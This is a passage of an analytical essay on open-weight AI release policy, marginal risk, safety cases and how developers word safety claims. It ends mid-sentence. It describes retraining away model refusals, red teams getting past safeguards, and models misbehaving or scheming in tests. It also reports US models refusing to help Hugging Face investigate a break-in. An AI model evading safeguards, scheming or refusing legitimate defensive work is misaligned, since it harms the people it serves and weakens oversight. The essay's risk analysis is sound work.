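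Restricting a model to selected defenders also leaves other defenders out. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported. Refusals meant for attackers can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems, leading American models declined to help, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

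Z.ai staged access to GLM-5.3 by holding back its weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. That is enough time to discover a serious problem but hardly enough to fix software in response.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which has published two open-weight models, proposes that developers widen access gradually and choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Early steps could include a service that the developer monitors, access for vetted defenders, and hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model without receiving its weights. What people learn at one step informs the next. A model that is too risky to publish today might be safe to publish later, once defences have improved.

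This order makes sense because some steps are easier to undo than others. A company that opens its service too widely can narrow access the following week, but it can't unpublish weights. If it waits, it can still decide whether to publish them. Users do without the weights in the meantime, though, and Thinking Machines adds that developers must move through the steps quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model that everyone has already overtaken.

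The difficulty comes at the final step, when the developer releases the weights. Six months of watching customers on a monitored service shows a developer how people behave when they expect to be watched, which is a poor guide to what they will do with a private copy. Testing the model without its refusals, and after someone has tried to restore any missing skills, gives better evidence about the risks of release. Thinking Machines says it ran such a worst-case study on its own models before publishing them. It also regards the removal of dangerous capabilities as an open research question and doesn't yet rely on it.

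A company's staged release also works only while its competitors hold back equally capable models. If a rival publishes one, attackers can use it while the cautious company's customers are still waiting. How much the next release matters then depends on its marginal risk (see "Marginal risk: comparison with what already exists").

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Supporters argue that criminals will get hold of open-weight models whatever the law says, so honest people should have them for defence. They also value independence, because if AI becomes essential to most work, a person who can only rent it depends on the rules, prices and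 continued goodwill of a few companies.

That independence has practical uses. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone. Safety researchers need weights too, because some of their experiments involve looking inside a model.

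The claim that criminals will get the models anyway is partly true. The best open-weight models come from China, so an American ban wouldn't stop their release. But a ban could keep such models off popular websites and out of easy-to-use apps, which would affect a teenager more than a professional hacker. Some signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia is the most obvious example, since it sells the chips that people use to run these models.

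Those who signed the letter could still disapprove of some releases. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models available.

Anthropic didn't sign. It said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander finds this ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to become dangerous hackers within a year. Whether the statement amounts to opposition depends on how well capability removal works. If a developer can remove the hacking ability from a good programming model, Anthropic's condition is a reasonable safety standard. If the best anyone can do is a drop from 90.5% to 81%, the condition rules out publishing any leading model. Anthropic would gain commercially from that, although this doesn't make its concern about misuse wrong.

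*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, goes further and argues for nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, much as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. According to Toner, their plan is for governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard the weights of dangerous models against theft, and developers to build in technical safeguards against misuse.

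Toner accepts most of this reasoning, including that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She disagrees about how long restriction can last. Tracking chips is feasible while a capability needs hundreds of thousands of them, but once it needs only eight in somebody's basement, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers. It would intrude on more and more people while stopping fewer and fewer attacks. She compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb shrank each year until the traces in a large plot of soil were enough.

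Toner's objection is convincing for a policy meant to last indefinitely. It is weaker for one meant to last a few years, especially for biological weapons, where T may be far longer than the present lag and each additional month could matter. Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want the shorter policy, which is close to her own view, though she thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the indefinite one. The quick arrival of GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to keep a capability scarce, but it isn't a fair test of their plan because no government had tried all of it.

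Alexander is neutral about open weights and would wait for early warnings. He argues that voters resent the cost of preparing for a disaster but demand action as soon as a small one happens, so campaigners should push for a restriction in advance only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He doesn't think it would be too late for hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects biological attacks to give warning too, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and most such attacks so far have killed nobody.

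Alexander admits that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts one while AI moves from the first level to the second. As a rough calculation, if attempts happen at random about once a year and the move takes two years, the chance of no attempt is about 14%. If it takes six months, the chance is about 61%. He also expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would lower both figures.

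A bigger problem for his plan is that published models can't be recalled. A ban that follows a warning applies only to later models. The model that caused the alarm would still be in circulation, as would every model published since, some of which might be considerably more dangerous. This is probably tolerable for hacking, because people can repair software after an attack. It is much less tolerable for biology, where a better model might already be on thousands of computers by the time someone uses an earlier one in a small attack.

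A warning is also harder to recognise when nobody can see how people use the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that no serious attack had been publicly linked to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and he thought this weakened the case for a ban. The absence of a known attack is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe. But attackers may take months to put a new tool to use, and an attack with a private copy leaves no record at the developer. The operator of a closed service might have detected the same attack while it was under way.

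People who oppose restrictions can use that point too, because a restriction may push misuse away from the services that could have detected it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects a hidden market to form around open-weight models, where sellers offer attackers access just as others already sell malware and stolen passwords. He complains that defenders, meanwhile, can't get the best closed model.

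Suppose that a monitored service catches a share c of the people who try to misuse it, before they do any harm. If the service turned all of them away instead, a share r would move to a private copy that works equally well. Turning them away then leaves more people free to do harm whenever

r > 1 − c.

If monitoring catches 30%, restriction backfires only when more than 70% move elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, 30% of casual users and 95% of persistent ones switched to an equally good substitute, so restriction would help with the casual users and backfire with the persistent ones. This assumes the private copy is as good as the closed model. If it is several months behind, some people who move will fail at things they could have done with the closed model, and restriction will work better than this calculation suggests.

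The American government had considered a ban on open weights and decided against it by September 2026, according to Mozilla.

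## Marginal risk: comparison with what already exists

Without a ban, each developer decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have both based such decisions largely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it.

The second quantity is the baseline, which is what would have happened if the weights had not been released. Nobody can observe this once the weights are public, so the developer has to estimate it, much as researchers studying pesticide bans had to estimate what the suicide rate would have been without the ban.

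### The 2024 framework

The most detailed method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask an analyst to go through six steps for each kind of misuse, and they work through two cases themselves:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Altering images sexually without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
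| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already had free automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already made such images |
| Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms could remove images, but the software had spread widely |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images, many made by people without special skills |
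| Ask how easily people could defend themselves | AI could help defenders too | Nobody could withdraw the models, but sites could remove versions built for abuse |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| **Added risk** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

In the second case, the worst thing anyone could produce had not changed much. A Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. The added risk came from many more people being able to make convincing images of a particular person.

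The verdict on software flaws is out of date. It rested on a lack of evidence in February 2024 and on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, and then of GLM-5.3, have made that assumption doubtful. A finding of "low" marginal risk should therefore include its date. This is consistent with the method of Kapoor and colleagues, who had said that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

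They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. The studies, they wrote, were not enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk. This does not show that the risk was low, although a developer who wants to publish a model may be tempted to read it that way. (Some of the paper's authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models.) According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

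The choice of baseline can determine whether a model's marginal risk is large or small. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with the world as it is, or with an alternative such as offering the same model only through a closed service. A model might add little risk beyond that of models people can already download, yet be much riskier as a download than as a service whose developer can suspend abusers. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

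The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models, but says that estimating it is complex and depends on context. It also warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable when the developer makes the decision.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked two questions about the larger model. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could retrain it to reach the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

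In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They trained away the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had real expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

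In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one in-house test and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The retrained model was generally stronger than three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, though often only slightly. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

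Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's safety advisory group agreed that the model had not reached "High", and the company released the model.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, because it measured what an attacker could turn the model into. Its main flaws bias the result in opposite directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which would make gpt-oss look riskier. But they also had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

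The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most that an attacker could extract from it. That is a sensible upper limit, but it doesn't account for the monitoring and suspensions that a closed service allows. The result is therefore good evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms, but weaker evidence of how much risk its release added.

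One of the biology tests may also have been too easy to separate the models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. It also reports that other open models did about as well, and that the best were within five points of the estimate for human experts. (In the retraining study, gpt-oss was slightly ahead of o3.) When every model scores close to the experts, a small gap between the models' scores doesn't show that they would be equally useful in a laboratory.

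Wallace and colleagues looked only at test scores. They acknowledge that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, and in how often they make things up.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, its standard was whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It said that not setting a new record for dangerous capabilities was important but not sufficient. It therefore also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use, for instance because people could customise it or give it pictures and sound as well as text.

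Thinking Machines' own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations then tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out skills relevant to hacking and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines then retrained the model to estimate the worst it could do. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

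That is hard to check from the published figures. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for dangerous capabilities and doesn't say how large an increase would count as material. It does report how well models handle harmful requests. On a test with adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78% and five other open-weight models scored between 36% and 77.6%. But people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals, so these scores are little help in judging the marginal risk of publishing the weights.

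Inkling also had no exact equivalent. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, no earlier open model with about a trillion weights and as long a memory for text could take in words, images and sound directly. The claim that it was "in line with other models" therefore involved a judgement that this combination didn't make harm easier. In the company's favour, few people could run Inkling at home, because even the compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. But other companies rent out access to Inkling, so users don't need their own chips, and how closely anyone monitors them depends on the company they rent from.

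### "Others already offer this"

Both decisions relied partly on an argument that developers can make about almost any model that isn't the best in the world. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Other available models do about as well on tests of the dangerous capability.
2. People who would misuse our model can get those models just as easily and cheaply.
3. Those models would serve them just as reliably.
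4. So our release will lead to very little harm that would not have happened anyway.
5. A release that adds so little harm is acceptable.

Developers usually have decent evidence for the first step because they can run tests. They have much less evidence for the next two steps, and changes in either can greatly increase harm even if the best test score stays the same.

Suppose that an existing model takes skill to set up, so only 200 people use it to attempt some crime, and 5% of them succeed. That makes 10 crimes. A new model performs no better, but it comes as a simple app, so 1,000 people use it and the same share succeed, which makes 50 crimes. If half of the 800 newcomers would otherwise have found an equally good substitute, there would have been 30 crimes without the release, so the release still adds 20. A test of the two models' performance would show no difference. Something similar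 happened with sexual images, which is why Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk even though photo editors already existed.

Cost matters most for crimes that depend on volume. A fraudster with $1,000 to spend can hold 1,000 conversations with possible victims at a dollar each, or 10,000 at ten cents each. If the same share of people fall for the scam, a model that is merely cheaper gives him ten times as many victims, unless he is limited by how many payments he can collect.

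Small differences in reliability at each step can also lead to large differences in success over a long task. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Some of the tests used on gpt-oss had margins of error several points wide, so a five-point gap can easily go undetected.

The number of attempts a model needs also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A model that needed ten tries would be far more useful to the attacker on a live system, even if both models eventually solved the same share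 of problems.

Sometimes all the premises hold. If a company publishes a model that is no better, cheaper or easier to use than one already on the same website, and everyone who might misuse it already knows about the other one, holding it back would prevent almost no misuse.

But this reasoning can be right for each developer and still lead to a bad result overall. Suppose three companies are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that its release adds no marginal risk, because the other two models will be available anyway, but the three releases together cause all the harm. Similarly, removing one pistol from California's approved list would probably prevent very few deaths, even if the total supply of pistols greatly affects how many people die.

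The last step, that a small addition is acceptable, depends on the size of the risk and on the benefits. If some kind of misuse already kills 1,000 people a year, a 1% increase means ten more deaths a year. A very useful model might justify that, but someone has to show that it does, and it isn't enough to point out that others already offer the same thing.

### Ten small increases

The argument is weakest when developers use it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, and that each developer regards 10% as immaterial. The total risk is then multiplied by

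1.1^10 ≈ 2.6.

The tenth developer compares its model with the ninth and finds a 10% increase, just as the others did. Compared with the world before the first release, the increase is about 159%. If the developers had all measured from that starting point and agreed to stop at 25%, the third release would have exceeded the limit, with an increase of 33%.

Testing may not detect increases of this size. If a model solves 30% of the problems on a dangerous-capability test, a 10% improvement takes it to 33%, which can be within the margin of error. All ten developers could then honestly report that they had found no clear difference. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out, and say that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well.

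The baseline has moved quickly. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025. Eleven months later, the open-weight models in Inkling's general comparison included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were only months behind the best closed models at hacking. The standard "no worse than other open models" therefore permitted much more than it had when OpenAI made its comparison.

Risk doesn't have to compound like this. If better defences cut the remaining risk by 10% after each release, they would slightly more than offset the risk that release added, and after ten releases the total would be about 10% lower than at the start (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Kapoor and colleagues include defences in their framework for this reason. But defences against hacking, for example, depend on people repairing flaws faster than attackers can use them, and a developer can't assume this will happen just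 because its own model adds little risk.

### Whose baseline?

Developers can fairly reply that each is responsible only for its own choice. A company that holds back a model can't withdraw its rivals' models, and its restraint may deprive users of real benefits without protecting anyone. On this view, governments or the industry as a whole should deal with the accumulated risk, and it is unreasonable to ask the tenth developer to offset the risk added by the first nine.

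Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies a stronger version of this argument to closed models. It says that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building models, and rivals can make the same argument about Anthropic.

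A baseline fixed to a date doesn't drift, and developers already use such baselines elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Under a rule like OpenAI's, a new model can't look harmless just because a rival recently released a similar one.

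A fixed baseline has a drawback, however. As the years pass, more and more models will exceed it, including some that make no practical difference because equally capable ones are everywhere. It shows how much risk AI has added since the chosen date, and therefore when joint action is overdue, but it can't tell one company whether its own restraint would help. A developer needs the current baseline for that decision. Publishing both figures would at least stop a small marginal risk from hiding a large total. (What a company may then claim about safety is a separate matter, for "How to word a claim that a model is safe".)

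### What the companies' rules say about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area the framework covers, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then relax its requirements in that area only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support that last claim. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

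The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it partly would. Two companies that both follow the rule can't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But the condition does little if a rival model has hardly any safeguards, since almost any safeguards would be stricter. An open-weight model whose refusals users can easily remove could be such a rival. GLM-5.3 looks like a possible example, though OpenAI would have to decide whether the model's hacking capabilities count as "High".

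Much then depends on the condition about overall risk, which raises the same problems as before. If OpenAI's model is more reliable or easier to use than the rival's, relaxing its safeguards could add a lot of harm even though the dangerous capability is already available. But the increase in risk may look small if OpenAI measures it from a baseline that the rival has just raised.

Anthropic's policy, last updated in July 2026, has no matching list of conditions for relaxing a safeguard. Instead, the company has dropped a broader promise, made in earlier versions, to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. The unconditional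 plans still include some protections, such as maintaining or improving its current safeguards against help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

The policy also makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use. If Anthropic decides that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's regular risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk, so a small figure for one shouldn't hide a large figure for the other.

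Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such a case, it promises to match or exceed their safeguards. Both promises require strong evidence about other companies' actions, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough to know whether either promise applies. Relying on marginal risk doesn't automatically require an outside review. The policy requires one when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

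## How to word a claim that a model is safe

A company that finds little marginal risk in a release may then tell the public that the model is safe. Most people will take that to mean more than the company tested. "The model is safe" can express at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims in one sentence

| What the developer may mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
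| The model behaves well in tests | Results on a described set of requests, including repeated attempts, with a definition of failure |
| The service around it blocks misuse | Attacks on the complete service, and figures on how many abusers the company catches and how many come back |
| Releasing it adds little risk | A comparison with what people could do without it, covering cost, ease of use and reliability as well as ability |
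| Harm in society will not rise | Counts or forecasts of the harm itself, allowing for other companies' releases, substitution and better defences |

A model's good behaviour in tests doesn't show that the service offering it blocks misuse. A model that refuses every openly criminal request may still write hundreds of harmless-looking emails for one fraudster if nobody monitors the account.

A service that blocks most misuse can still add a lot of risk. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a crime that no other tool makes possible, and the service stops 95% of them. If a fifth of the other 50 succeed, the release has led to ten crimes that would not have happened. A service that stops only half of the 1,000 would add almost no risk if an equally good model without safeguards were already free to download.

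Even if releasing a model adds only a small risk, total harm can still rise, because several companies' releases can together cause harm that none of them causes alone. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to any release, such as banks dropping a check on payments.

If fraud stays level for a year after a model's release, that doesn't show the model is safe either. The model may have reliably refused to help with fraud, but it's also possible that criminals were slow to adopt it, or that better checks at the banks offset the harm it did.

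### A defined way to fail

California can certify a pistol because its law defines an "unsafe handgun". Some people who work on AI safety argue that the same condition applies to AI, so a system with no defined way to be unsafe cannot be called safe. Engineers check a product against a requirement it could fail, and that requirement depends on how the product will be used. A brake good enough for a bicycle would be useless on a lorry. A general-purpose language model has no agreed list of uses or forbidden results, and people keep discovering new ways for it to go wrong. Testers can look for known faults, but if they find none, the model still hasn't met any safety standard. The strongest version of the argument is that a model released without such a standard is unsafe.

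The objection is that writing a standard doesn't change the product. A pistol that passed California's drop test in 2001 would have survived the same drop in 1999, before the rule applied. Without a standard, people know less about the model, but the model is no more dangerous. A standard may also be poor, and then meeting it proves little. Testers can sometimes rule out a particular danger without a complete standard. For example, a model that can't write working code won't write working malware in any setting.

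This objection refutes the strong conclusion. Calling every model without a standard "unsafe" would be misleading, and would probably annoy engineers who might otherwise agree. But the weaker conclusion still holds, because it is about what a developer can justifiably claim. A developer that hasn't decided what would count as failure can report what its testers found, but has no basis for calling the model "safe".

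Developers can set their own standards before they test. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This defines failure clearly and accounts for persistent users.

A company's own standard may still be too lenient. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for publishing weights, so one company can publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that, under the EU's AI Act, the safety team and its managers shouldn't make the moral part of that decision alone, and should investigate what society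 as a whole finds acceptable. In older industries, that can be as easy as looking up a number in an approved technical standard, but no such number exists for the newest AI models.

### The parts of a complete claim

Besides the standard for failure, a reader needs to know what the developer assessed. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and test results for one may not apply to the other. A developer that publishes weights needs to assess the modified models people can make from them, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it to.

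The claim should also state who has access to the model. A result for a few hundred vetted laboratories poorly predicts what will happen when anyone with a credit card can use it. The claim should specify which users and harms the assessment covered, since a safeguard that stops novices in biology may do nothing to stop professional fraudsters. A claim of "low risk" should also say what the risk is being compared with, such as the company's previous model, the rival models available on a certain date, or a world without AI.

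Developers most easily forget to say when a safety claim lapses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Fable 5, whose alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts harmfully, Anthropic had already rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying signs. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low instead of very low. It had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during hacking tests. Anthropic was right to disclose the change, but someone who read only the July document would not know about it.

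One- or two-word ratings make such changes hard to follow. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the rating in the detailed section was "very low". Few readers could have told which was right, because neither rating corresponds to a number they could check.

A lapse date could simply be six months after release, but tying the lapse to an event is often more useful. A claim about a closed model might lapse when someone publishes a widely effective way past its safeguards, when the company connects the model to powerful new tools, or when someone steals the weights.

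### A safety case, step by step

Engineers in fields such as aviation support a claim more thoroughly, with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence or expert judgement supports each one. A critic can then dispute a particular step.

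Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a case for an imaginary developer. Its AI assistant could help novices carry out a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards, and people can use it only through the developer's service. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. To do so, it has to support three narrower claims:

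1. The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route.
2. The safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk from that route below T.
3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

To test the safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people whose job is to get past the safeguards) tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester takes to get a given number of answers. Testers whom the service would have banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

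An "uplift model" then converts time into harm. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year (a), the average damage from a success (D), how long people are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with the time they spend. The yearly risk is

a × D × (average chance of success),

and the uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose that a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q useful requests a day, so that r requests take r ÷ Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

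chance of success after r ÷ Q + E(r) days, with safeguards = chance after r ÷ Q days, without them.

In an invented example, 100 novices a year each spend four months on an attack. Without the assistant, 1% succeed, or one a year. With an unprotected assistant, 6% would succeed after four months and 2% after two. If getting past the safeguards takes half their time, the novices get only two months of help, and two succeed. The uplift is one successful attack a year, which the developer multiplies by D and compares with T.

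### Where availability enters the safety case

The baseline depends on which other tools exist. Suppose a rival now releases an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, novices switch to it, and six attacks a year succeed whether or not the original assistant exists. If the original developer includes the rival in its baseline, the uplift from its own assistant falls from one attack to zero, so its safety case becomes stronger even though the number of attacks has tripled.

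Clymer and colleagues state their main claim in two ways. They say once that the assistant does not "pose" risk above a certain level and once that it does not "increase" risk above that level, but their calculation supports only the second version.

They also assume a fixed number of attempts each year. In the invented example, if an easy assistant attracted another 200 novices, six attacks would succeed instead of two, and the uplift would be five instead of one. The red team would still take just as long to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious. To do this for the number of attempts, the developer would have to estimate how many people the assistant itself might attract, which is very hard before release.

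The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Claiming that the model is safe against a well-funded group of biologists would require a separate argument. The case also depends on the assumption that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That would be plainly untrue if the weights were published, and it would stop being true of a closed model if someone stole a copy.

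Clymer and colleagues allow for people sharing methods of attack. The company keeps testing after release, buys such methods on black markets, and gives itself a month to respond when the estimated risk is on course to pass the threshold. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards appears suddenly, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because each attack takes a long time to prepare. This approach would not work for a harm that takes an afternoon, such as making a sexualised image of a classmate. The researchers say it is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm.

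Many of the numbers would come from expert surveys, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is still more useful than a refusal rate alone, because someone who thinks an assistant would attract more attackers can change the value of a and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Three claims, rewritten

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, and the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's own rules. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI then said it believed that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under those rules. This is better than "safe", because OpenAI names the standard it applied. But the sentence doesn't indicate which attackers OpenAI had in mind or what would change its view. The jailbreak scores in the system card also come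 from attacks on the model without the service's additional filters, so they measure only one layer of protection. A more exact version could read:

> Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI attacked the model without its service's filters, and the model resisted better than earlier OpenAI models did. After also testing the service's other protections, OpenAI judged that offering the model through its own service met the company's standard for guarding against severe harm. These tests do not show what someone could do with stolen weights. OpenAI will review its judgement if a method becomes known that defeats the safeguards for most hacking requests.

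The last sentence is a promise that OpenAI would have to agree to, since test results can't supply one.

For an open-weight model, a good example is Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk. Since its model card left out the relevant scores and didn't define "material", the company could have written:

> In tests before its release in July 2026, Inkling's dangerous capabilities were in line with those of other open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab also retrained the model to estimate the most harm it could do, and judged that publishing the weights would add little risk. The company has not published the scores behind this judgement or set a figure for how much added risk would be too much. The judgement applies to the models and retraining methods available in July 2026.

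A lapse date is less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. When a claim about a closed model lapses, the company can restrict the service while it investigates. Thinking Machines can't recall Inkling, so a lapsed claim would serve only as a warning to defenders and a reason for other developers not to use Inkling as proof that a similar release is harmless.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the comparative claim that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The evidence includes tests with difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

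Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle a random 10% of requests. If a tester collects only the requests that the older model mishandled, the older model will score 0% on them and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI's tests are probably much less skewed, since the "existing models" may include some older than Sol. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests also came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to create training data, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise them.

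"Safer" also covers only how the model responds. Astra is considerably better at hacking than its predecessors, and OpenAI found that its written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. If a new model gives harmful help half as often, but each piece of help is three times as likely to lead to a successful crime, harm rises by half. The comparison could therefore read:

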